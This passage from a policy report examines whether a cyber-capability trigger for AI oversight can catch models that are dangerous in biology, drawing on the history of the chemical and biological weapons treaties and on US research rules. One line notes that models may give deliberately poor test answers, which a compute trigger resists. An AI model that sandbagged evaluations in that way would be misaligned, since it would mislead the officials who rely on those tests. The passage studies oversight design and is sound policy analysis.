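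The opposite kind of model, good at biology but below the cyber threshold, is the greater concern for public safety. None of these experiments produced one by removing hacking ability, and doing so is probably hard. On Zero Energy, the models drew on knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography, which paying customers want a model to have. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but much hacking knowledge is not of that kind.

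Adding biological data may be an easier way to build the drug makers' model from Section 6. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues mostly became good at a family of viruses only if they had trained on data from that family. If general models behave similarly, a company could build it just by training on unusual biological data.

One company could also sell both kinds of model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a full one, and finds that the developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently. The two versions might have nearly the same hacking score but very different abilities in biology. A single cyber designation could not distinguish them, so officials would have to test each version's biology abilities separately.

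Some of this separation is already happening out of public view. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. A developer could change its filter between two releases, which would change the relationship between a model's hacking and biology abilities, and no one could tell from the hacking score.

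## How chemical and biological weapons came under separate treaties

Governments had to choose between one broad rule and several narrow ones long before AI. In 1925 they banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in a single treaty. In 1972 they banned the possession of biological weapons and left chemical weapons for later. The chemical treaty followed in 1993 and provided for inspectors, which the biological treaty still lacks.

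The history of these treaties can help show what happens to a danger after governments decide to deal with a related one separately. It doesn't show how well a hacking test finds dangerous models, because a weapons treaty prohibits something, while an AI trigger only picks out models for a closer look.

### A gas ban with an extra clause

The Geneva Protocol of June 17, 1925, grew out of the use of poison gas in the First World War. Zanders (2026) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the League of Nations was slow to take up the subject. In 1920 its military advisers argued that gas was no crueller than other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers, and that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone from using it in war. The French delegate René Viviani thought it impossible to prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder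 than preventing the manufacture of guns.

Public opinion kept the issue under discussion. Five powers signed a treaty against gas in Washington in 1922, but France objected to the treaty's rules on submarines and refused to ratify it. Three years later, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed a new gas ban. The Polish delegation suggested extending it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", which took only one clause.

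Germ weapons were easy to add to the Protocol because it required so little of governments. It bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets governments make and stockpile both, and it created no inspectors, who would have needed to know about both. Its parties are bound only toward one another, and many reserved the right to retaliate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says these reservations made the Protocol a promise not to use the weapons first.

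The broad wording did have an advantage in wartime. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that "no gas" is a limit each side can expect the other to recognise, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

### Britain proposes to start with biology

After the Second World War, diplomats tried to ban the weapons themselves. They discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years without reaching agreement.

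In August 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones. Governments disagreed about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, and any new chemical treaty would reopen that dispute. Some also thought they might need chemical weapons in a future war, since armies had used them on a large scale before. Biological weapons had fewer defenders, and most people found them even more abhorrent.

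Britain accepted in its paper that full verification was impossible for either chemical or biological weapons, and it did not argue that a biological ban would be easier to check. Doctors and vets need many of the organisms that can be used as weapons, and a makeshift laboratory can grow them quickly and cheaply. In July 1969 the minister responsible, Fred Mulley, submitted a draft treaty and told Parliament it was a step toward eliminating both kinds of weapon, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

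Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008) summarises archival research by the historian Susan Wright, who gives a less idealistic account. An internal report by the strategist Hedley Bull had suggested that biological weapons were not very useful, and British officials concluded that Britain could give them up without changing the balance of power with the Soviet bloc. A reader with detailed knowledge of the British files replied that the main motive was to keep disarmament moving after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Both could be right, since a government that wanted another disarmament treaty would naturally pick a weapon it didn't need.

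President Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), a thesis by an American army officer, attributed the decision to public pressure, arms control aims and doubts about the weapons. The National Security Council had judged biological weapons unsuitable for retaliation, and their effects were hard to predict or control.

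Much of the public pressure was about chemicals, though. Critics objected to the tear gas and defoliants that American forces used in Vietnam. In March 1968, more than 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. Under the focusing-event theory in Section 2, this pressure should have led to a rule about chemical weapons. Instead, Nixon made his most sweeping concession on biological weapons, which his advisers considered the least useful.

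### The arguments in 1970

The Soviet Union and its allies had a rival draft that banned both chemical and biological weapons, and twelve non-aligned countries also wanted to deal with the two together. The American ambassador, James Leonard, answered them on August 27, 1970, in a speech printed in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970).

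Leonard said that biological weapons took effect too slowly to be much use for deterrence, while chemical weapons worked immediately on a battlefield and one side's stock discouraged the other from using its own. He concluded that a government that gave up biological weapons would have no reason to make more chemical ones. He rejected the argument that the two belonged together because both attack living things, saying that bullets also do so.

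He argued mainly that biological weapons presented "a relatively simple disarmament problem" and chemical weapons a very complex one. A chemical treaty would have to deal with chlorine, an industrial chemical that the German army had released from ordinary containers at Ypres in 1915, and with tear gas, which police used in more than sixty countries. It would also need reliable verification, because a country that secretly kept a large stock could gain a significant military advantage.

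The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, replied six days later, as the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-Third Meeting* (1970) shows. He accused the United States of wanting to keep chemical weapons for wars like Vietnam. He argued that banning only biological weapons would strengthen advocates of chemical warfare, encourage stockpiling and weaken the Geneva Protocol. He quoted the Egyptian delegate, who saw no reason to start with the weapon that armies were less likely to use.

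Roshchin also found it inconsistent that the Americans accepted a provision in the British draft letting countries take complaints to the UN Security Council, but called a similar provision in the socialist draft inadequate. Leonard's argument about military advantage partly explains the difference, since cheating on a chemical ban seemed more likely to affect the outcome of a war than cheating on a biological one.

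Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Leonard was therefore wrong to stress that armies had used chemical weapons but never biological ones, which he said showed that the two weapons were different.

The most practical objection was that governments might waste their best chance of a chemical ban by settling for a less important one. *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of American briefing notes from July, suggested replying that many countries could afford biological weapons, and that molecular genetics might produce agents against which there was no reasonable defence. These were good reasons to ban biological weapons quickly, but they did not show that a chemical ban would follow.

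Later events provide a rough test of what each side predicted:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union: a separate ban would weaken the Geneva Protocol | The United States, which had signed the Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it, did so in 1975 |
| Soviet Union: governments would build up chemical weapons | Iraq built and used them in the 1980s; the United States resumed production in 1987 |
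| Soviet Union: the American position meant that no chemical ban would ever come | A chemical ban opened for signature in 1993 |
| United States: a chemical ban could take many years | It took 21 years after the biological treaty |

The prediction of a chemical build-up looks best in hindsight, but it is hard to connect the build-up in either Iraq or the United States to the biological ban. Iraq was fighting a long war against Iran, and American officials justified new production by pointing to Soviet stocks.

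### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union changed its position on March 30, 1971, and submitted its own draft treaty on biological weapons. Three weeks earlier, Sweden's Alva Myrdal had called for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, according to the chronology in CBW Events' *March 2021 selections* (2021). In *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, White House staff member Guhin thought Moscow expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. Press reports noted that the announcement coincided with the opening of a Communist Party congress.

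The UN General Assembly adopted the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as Tuzmukhamedov records. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972. The convention bans developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins except for peaceful purposes, a test known as the general purpose criterion. The preamble to the convention's official text (1972) calls the agreement "a first possible step" toward a ban on chemical weapons.

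The treaty provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had a veto. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger (1971) told Nixon that every American agency accepted this because effective inspections would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and because biological weapons were of doubtful use.

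Wright concluded that Britain and America also wanted to protect secret activities and commercial information. The reader who disputed her account said that experts sincerely considered a ban unverifiable, that the Soviet bloc would not have accepted inspections, and that Britain had fought to keep a procedure for investigating alleged attacks. Kissinger's memo partly supports both accounts. He doubted that inspections could work without being intrusive, but he also worried about their effect on the United States.

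Putting chemical and biological weapons in separate treaties made this bargain easier. The Americans would not have accepted a complaints procedure as the only check on Soviet chemical weapons. They were willing to do without inspectors for biological weapons because they considered them less useful.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it. After 1972, it expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

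Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years.

The split does not explain why Soviet leaders cheated. They had run a biological weapons programme for decades before signing the biological treaty, and they secretly developed new nerve agents while negotiating the chemical one. The joint treaty that Roshchin wanted would not have stopped them either, because it relied on national controls and complaints to the Security Council and so would have had much the same weakness as the biological treaty.

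The lack of inspectors made cheating easier. A few scientists with a small laboratory can hide almost anywhere, but the Soviet programme had large factories and testing grounds. Regular inspections might well have found signs of it, or at least made it harder to conceal. The obstacle to inspections in 1971 was mainly political, because neither superpower wanted foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

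Separating biological from chemical weapons therefore contributed indirectly, by making a treaty without inspections possible. But in 1971 the most likely alternative was no treaty, which would have left the Soviet programme legal.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The end of the Cold War and the chemical treaty gave governments a second chance to add checks to the 1972 treaty on biological weapons. In 1995, after experts had examined possible ways of checking for these weapons, negotiators began work on a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the treaty. Their mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible", two aims that Kissinger had thought incompatible.

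In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said the approach that had worked for other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". The United States argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations ended without an agreement.

Mahley's technical objection was serious. An army that wants to use chemical weapons on a large scale needs tonnes of them, along with factories and storage sites. A biological weapons programme can destroy its stock and later grow more from a small sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also need. Britain had already made much the same point in 1968.

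But technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because America's European allies knew the same facts and were ready to accept the draft. The new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control treaties in general, and drug companies worried about their trade secrets. Other countries also objected, especially over export controls, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

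Having separate treaties probably mattered more in 2001 than in the Soviet case. Once the chemical treaty existed, a government could reject biological inspections and still keep the chemical inspections it wanted. In a joint negotiation, it would have risked losing both. But a joint negotiation might also have collapsed over biology and left the world without chemical inspectors.

### Two institutions of very different size

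The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The biological treaty had no permanent staff at all until 2006, when its members set up a small support unit in Geneva. The staff and budget figures below are approximate:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
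|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent body | Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament office | OPCW |
| Staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | About $2 million | About €80 million |
| Declarations | Yearly reports, which many governments do not submit | Compulsory, covering weapons and relevant industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Military and industrial sites |
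| If a member suspects cheating | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | It can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country |
| Scientific advice | No permanent body | A standing Scientific Advisory Board |

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the membership figure for the biological treaty. The two treaties differ in resources because of the duties in each text, not because of membership, which is about the same for both. The OPCW had to supervise the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which it finished in 2023, while the biological treaty gave its members no operation to staff.

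Money causes conflict at the OPCW too. Its member states adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus for the first time since 2018, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025).

The chemical treaty's inspection powers have not always stopped violations, and no government has ever requested a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, according to OPCW investigators, who could at least collect evidence and publish their findings. Under the biological treaty, the Security Council received its first formal complaint in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. The council declined to open an investigation.

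The UN secretary-general's power to investigate alleged attacks, in place since 1987, still covers both chemical and biological weapons. Zanders traces its legal basis to the Geneva Protocol. By July 2024, governments had nominated more than 630 experts and 90 laboratories to help with investigations. The power covers only the use of these weapons, so it would not have applied to a secret stockpile like the Soviet one.

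### Poisons that both treaties cover

Toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. Like nerve gas and unlike a virus, they do not reproduce. Nixon renounced them in February 1970 partly because, as Ramsden explains, outsiders would struggle to distinguish a factory making toxins in quantity from one making biological agents. The American briefing notes gave similar reasons for including toxins in the biological treaty.

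The chemical treaty also covers toxins, because its definition of a toxic chemical applies whatever the chemical's origin. Yet a chapter in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* describes something close to neglect of toxins under the two treaties. For two decades, the OPCW concentrated on destroying declared stockpiles, while the biological treaty's members concentrated on germs. By the chapter's count, the term "toxin weapons" appears 16 times in the final document of the biological treaty's 2022 review conference, always in quotations of the treaty's full title.

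The chemical treaty applies its strictest controls to only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but even this short list caused a problem. Saxitoxin causes a form of shellfish poisoning, and laboratories need small samples to diagnose it. The treaty required 30 days' notice before one country could send a sample to another, which was far too slow during a suspected outbreak. The OPCW exempted small diagnostic quantities from this requirement in 1999.

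In 2023 a group of the OPCW's scientific advisers identified nine toxins or families of toxins as the most relevant to investigations of alleged use. Seven of them, including botulinum toxin, are outside the strictest controls. The advisers recommended that the OPCW strengthen its ability to investigate these nine and draw on expertise from other fields. The chapter concludes that the OPCW cannot yet properly investigate an attack with even these toxins, although it has begun to address the problem.

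**Bioregulators.** Bioregulators are chemicals the body makes to control breathing, blood pressure, mood and sleep. Some could incapacitate or kill in the wrong dose. They fit the chemical treaty's definition if someone uses them as weapons, and members of the biological treaty have taken a broad view of what counts as a toxin, so a lack of law is not the main problem. The chapter cites a 2022 review of research on toxins and bioregulators by bodies with military links in six countries. In all six, the review found work that other countries might consider worrying. Defensive research can look much like weapons research, and the chemical treaty, which covers bioregulators most clearly, has an inspection system designed around other chemicals.

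The chemical treaty also permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments long disagreed about the scope of this exemption. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 OPCW members decided, with a minority voting against, that police may not use airborne chemicals that act on the central nervous system. That decision should also cover many bioregulators.

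### Chemistry and biology converge

The division between the treaties made more sense in 1972, when factories made chemicals through chemical reactions and biologists worked mainly with whole organisms. Companies can now engineer yeast to produce a drug, and chemists can synthesize toxins and pieces of DNA.

In a 2014 report on this convergence, the OPCW's scientific advisers said that making a chemical with the help of living cells should count as producing it by synthesis, so that a factory would not be exempt from the rules just because it used microbes. They also recommended closer contact with experts on the biological treaty. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series Switzerland started the same year, which brings scientists, industry and policymakers together to monitor how advances affect both treaties.

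Regular meetings can reveal a gap in a treaty, but inspectors still have only the powers the treaty grants them. If the OPCW learned that a laboratory was engineering a dangerous virus, it would have no authority to inspect the laboratory for that reason. Executive Order 14409 leaves a similar gap for AI models that are dangerous only in biology.

### Attempts to strengthen the biological treaty

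In 2022 the members of the biological treaty set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments and the treaty's institutions, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The members want to create two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

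Progress has been slow because substantive decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. At a session in February 2026, delegates agreed on a draft paragraph about enlarging the support unit but left the staff numbers blank (CBW Events, 2026). The group's tenth session opened in Geneva on December 7. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, and warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

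Some people worry that even a stronger treaty would focus on too few dangers. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and materials, along with risks from AI. The 1972 text is already broad enough for this, but a treaty's members can still pay attention to only a few of the weapons it prohibits.

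### What waiting for a joint treaty would have cost

This history gives critics of narrow rules a good argument. In 1972, governments promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and they did, but they never completed the biological treaty. More than 50 years later, it has four staff and no inspectors. Section 2 described the hope that officials could extend a narrow AI rule once it was working. As with the biological treaty, they may instead move on to the next danger and leave the first rule weak.

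The strongest argument for separate treaties is that a joint negotiation would probably have delayed any ban on possessing biological weapons until 1993. The chemical talks took that long even without covering biological weapons. Negotiators had to settle how to handle industrial chemicals, tear gas and inspections of private companies, and they reached agreement only as the Cold War was ending.

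Those were bad decades to have no ban, because scientists first combined DNA from different species in the early 1970s, and biological weapons soon looked more promising to military planners than they had to Nixon's advisers. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, Iraq or South Africa from running secret programmes. But it turned an American policy that any later president could have reversed into a legal commitment, and it left other governments with no open justification for building such weapons. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could also accuse Moscow of violating the treaty and press it to stop.

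A joint treaty in 1993 might have provided the inspectors that the ban on biological weapons still lacks, but no one in 1971 could have counted on that. In its 1968 paper, Britain had described the choice as one between new obligations and "doing nothing at all", which was close to the truth given how long the chemical talks lasted.

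## Lists of substances and general definitions in weapons control

A treaty that banned only named poisons would go out of date whenever a chemist invented a new one. The biological and chemical treaties avoid this with the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon mainly by what its owner intends to do with it. Article I of the biological treaty bans toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, according to *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute. The same wording applies to microbes.

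The chemical treaty uses a similar test. Under Article II, toxic chemicals count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

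The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory can keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government would struggle to justify keeping several tonnes for that purpose. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so they have to treat the quantity as evidence of them.

### What the schedules add

An inspector cannot tell from a definition based on purpose which building to visit, so the chemical treaty also has three lists of substances, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals that governments are known to have developed for war, plus the key ingredients for the last stage of making them. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that can be used as weapons or ingredients but that industry may make in large quantities for ordinary purposes. Schedule 2 falls between the two. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules identify chemicals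 for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The duties for Schedule 1 are strict. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that a country can run one small production plant, one facility for protective work, and one or more for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, report every year on past and planned work, notify the OPCW of transfers to other countries, and admit inspectors.

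An unlisted nerve agent is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to hurt people, and a government that owns such a weapon must declare it. Inspectors visit some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. But a small laboratory that says it is doing protective research can work on an unlisted agent without triggering the Schedule 1 duties. If the research is a cover for a weapons programme, routine inspections are unlikely to reveal it.

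### The Novichok nerve agents

The Soviet Union developed Novichok, a group of nerve agents, during the Cold War, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The treaty's original schedules did not name these agents. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022), a former OPCW official, describes how people wrote openly about them for years but contradicted one another. The OPCW's scientific advisers could not confirm any of the claims when they reviewed them in 2011, so inspectors had no verified description to put on a list.

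On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A second poisoning with the same agent, in nearby Amesbury at the end of June, killed Dawn Sturgess.

The chemical was not on any schedule, but using it still breached the treaty, because the general definition covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. Britain also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, and that accusation did not depend on the schedules either.

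Changing the list took much longer than identifying the poison. Guatemala raised the possibility in April 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a formal joint proposal in October, and Russia then submitted its own. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February, largely because one of its five groups of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the approval and Burundi objected to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full membership.

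Russia eventually dropped the disputed group, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. They were the first changes to the schedules since 1997.

The governments also disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal described whole families of chemicals, which by one count Kelle cites include about 300 billion possible substances, even without some of the variants. Russia named far fewer substances. Critics of the broad version said it might include chemicals that were not very toxic, but also that two families might not be enough, so they saw a risk of both errors described in Section 1.

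### What listing changed

Starting in June 2020, governments had to declare any facility already working on the newly listed agents if that work was to continue in 2021. The deadline was October 2. Kelle could not establish how many governments this affected but inferred that it affected some. Members also had to check how their own laws regulated the chemicals. The OPCW added data on the agents to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples.

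Listing the nerve agent earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. If Russia was hiding a weapons programme, as Britain alleged, it was already ignoring one duty to declare and would probably have ignored another. Listing has more influence on governments that intend to comply. It also helps show that an undeclared laboratory has broken a rule, since nobody has to prove what the staff intended.

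Listing can also be risky. Scientists needed information about the agents to write a useful entry and to help laboratories detect them, but delegates repeatedly worried that sharing it would help others make the agents. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 may be secret for a similar reason, though a hacking score reveals much less than a description of a poison.

In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent that was closely related to the newly listed ones but not covered by any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. He still considers the schedules useful for verification, but wanted the treaty's members to also reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

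The broad definition did not lead to an investigation inside Russia. An OPCW team was ready but never went. Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia in October 2021, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The treaty clearly covered the poison, so the main obstacle was political.

### A frog toxin and two treaties

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says poisoning was highly likely the cause of death and accuses Russia of breaching both treaties. But the five governments took the matter only to the OPCW.

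According to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026), Russia's representative denied the accusation and said the OPCW could not even discuss it, because such toxins fall under the biological treaty. The chemical treaty contradicts this, since it covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin". The Lieber Institute concludes that both treaties apply but that only the chemical one has a mechanism for investigating.

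The Lieber Institute also notes that the chemical treaty's lists leave out many toxins, so routine declarations and inspections don't cover them. A broad definition gave the five governments grounds to complain after Navalny's death, but routine inspectors would have had little reason to look for this kind of poison beforehand.

### American rules for risky biological research

The United States has had a similar argument about lists in its rules for research that could make a germ more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists reported that a 2012 policy applied to 15 named agents and toxins, which the government considered the most open to deliberate misuse. No experiment on any other agent or toxin needed a review under that policy. A separate 2017 framework covered germs that could cause a pandemic.

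The Biden administration's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined and widened these rules. It lengthened the list of agents and added a second category for any pathogen that an experiment could reasonably be expected to make capable of causing a pandemic. The Trump administration's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then dropped the list.

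| Policy | Which agents | Which experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Those that could make the agent more harmful, for example more lethal |
| 2024, Category 1 | A longer set of official lists | Nine kinds of outcome, if the results could easily be misused to pose a significant threat |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that an experiment could make able to | Four kinds of outcome or action, if they pose a significant threat |
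| 2026 | Any biological agent, including toxins from living things | Seven kinds of outcome, if the consequences for society could be significant |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new or stronger harmful properties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy on May 7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

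In July 2025, an analyst at the same service reported that the older policies still governed research (Kuiken, 2025). The White House's 120-day deadline for replacing them passed in early September. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later, and the government released it on July 28 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent review body. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their own guidance, due in mid-January 2027, and the review system exists.

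The U.S. government describes the new policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". That slightly exaggerates the change, since the second category of the 2024 policy did not depend on a list either. The Federal Select Agent Program still uses a list to regulate who may possess, use or transfer certain germs and toxins, and unlike the research policies, it has the force of law. The American system, like the chemical treaty, therefore uses a broad definition for some purposes and a list for others.

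### The work a broad definition creates

Suppose a plant scientist wants to know whether a mild fungus that lives on one crop could infect another. Under the 2012 policy, the scientist could get an answer in a minute by checking the 15 names. The 2026 policy requires the scientist to judge whether the experiment might extend the range of plants the fungus can infect and whether this could do significant harm to agriculture, and two competent reviewers could disagree on both questions.

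The policy is meant to make these judgements checkable. Scientists must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Someone who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Such penalties may lead cautious scientists to avoid useful work that is probably allowed. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the restrictions would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

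Despite this broad definition, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, an approach that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with a ban on funding.

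The American cyber order would not cover the DNA model from Section 3, because the model cannot hack. The American research policy would generally not restrict the model until someone planned to make one of its designs in a laboratory.

### Carrying the lesson over to AI

Kelle and the Lieber Institute draw lessons for weapons treaties, and neither applies them to AI triggers, so that inference is this report's own. The division of labour between broad definitions and lists seems to carry over best. A broad definition lets a government respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, while a list gives inspectors something definite to look for.

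Executive Order 14409 resembles a list with one entry, advanced cyber capabilities, and has no general clause to cover other risks. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had worked this way, Britain could not have called the Salisbury poisoning a breach until the members had added the nerve agent to the schedules. The EU's rules are closer to the convention because they combine a broad definition of systemic risk with four named dangers.

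A broad phrase is not enough by itself, though. The phrase "national security risks", which the cyber framework reportedly uses, doesn't specify that testers should look for biological dangers. The biological treaty has a similar weakness, because it has a broad definition but no inspectors to apply it.

The purpose test is hard to apply to AI. A company that trains a general chatbot nearly always has lawful aims, and the harm comes from what some users do with it. In a loss-of-control incident, perhaps nobody intends any harm. A general clause for AI would have to depend on what a model can do or how it behaves, which is harder to establish than the identity of a chemical. OPCW laboratories could agree on what the Salisbury poison was, but a model's score on a hacking test can change with the software it runs with.

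A tonne of nerve agent is better evidence of a weapons programme than a gram, but quantity is also no help in judging AI models, because anyone with one copy of a model's files can make more. Copying also makes a late listing less useful. After June 2020, anyone who wanted more of a listed Novichok agent still had to make it, and the new rules applied to its production. Designating an open model after its release would not affect the copies people already have. Germs are a closer comparison than chemicals here, because they also multiply.

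A Schedule 1 chemical also has few peaceful uses, so strict limits do society little harm. Frontier models have mostly harmless uses, and the same model may write software, answer medical questions and find security holes. Rules as strict as those for Schedule 1 would therefore do much more harm. Schedule 3, which covers widely used industrial chemicals, is a better match for these models.

A narrow rule can also benefit from one model having many abilities. Once a hacking test has led to a model's review, officials can also test it for biological dangers, whereas listing one chemical does not give inspectors another to examine. This advantage disappears if the model is dangerous only in biology, because the hacking test will not flag it for review.

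AI changes much faster than the treaty's lists. Models went from completing their first AISI network to completing AISI's hardest one in about eight months. Adding Novichok agents to the treaty's lists took more than three times as long. Most of that delay came from negotiations among governments, so a single agency could update a list much faster. But unlike the chemical treaty, which has a procedure for adding new poisons, Executive Order 14409 has no procedure for adding biology to its trigger.

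## Proposals for triggers based on general capability

A government could select models by their overall ability and then decide what to test them for, which would avoid having to add dangers to a list one at a time. Such a rule uses a general-capability trigger, which is based on overall ability, or a proxy for it, rather than on a particular danger. The main candidates are training compute, a combined score from many tests, distance from the leading model, and the developer's size or spending.

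How accurate the trigger must be depends on what it leads to. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and thought a clear statement of a policy's goals should guide their design. The government can accept catching many harmless models if crossing the threshold leads only to a week of tests, but every mistake has serious consequences if it leads to a ban on release until officials approve.

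### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Safeguards and deliberately poor test answers can't change the figure. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total.

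The main problem is that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an old model, or use more inference compute, which means running the finished model for longer on each problem. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts.

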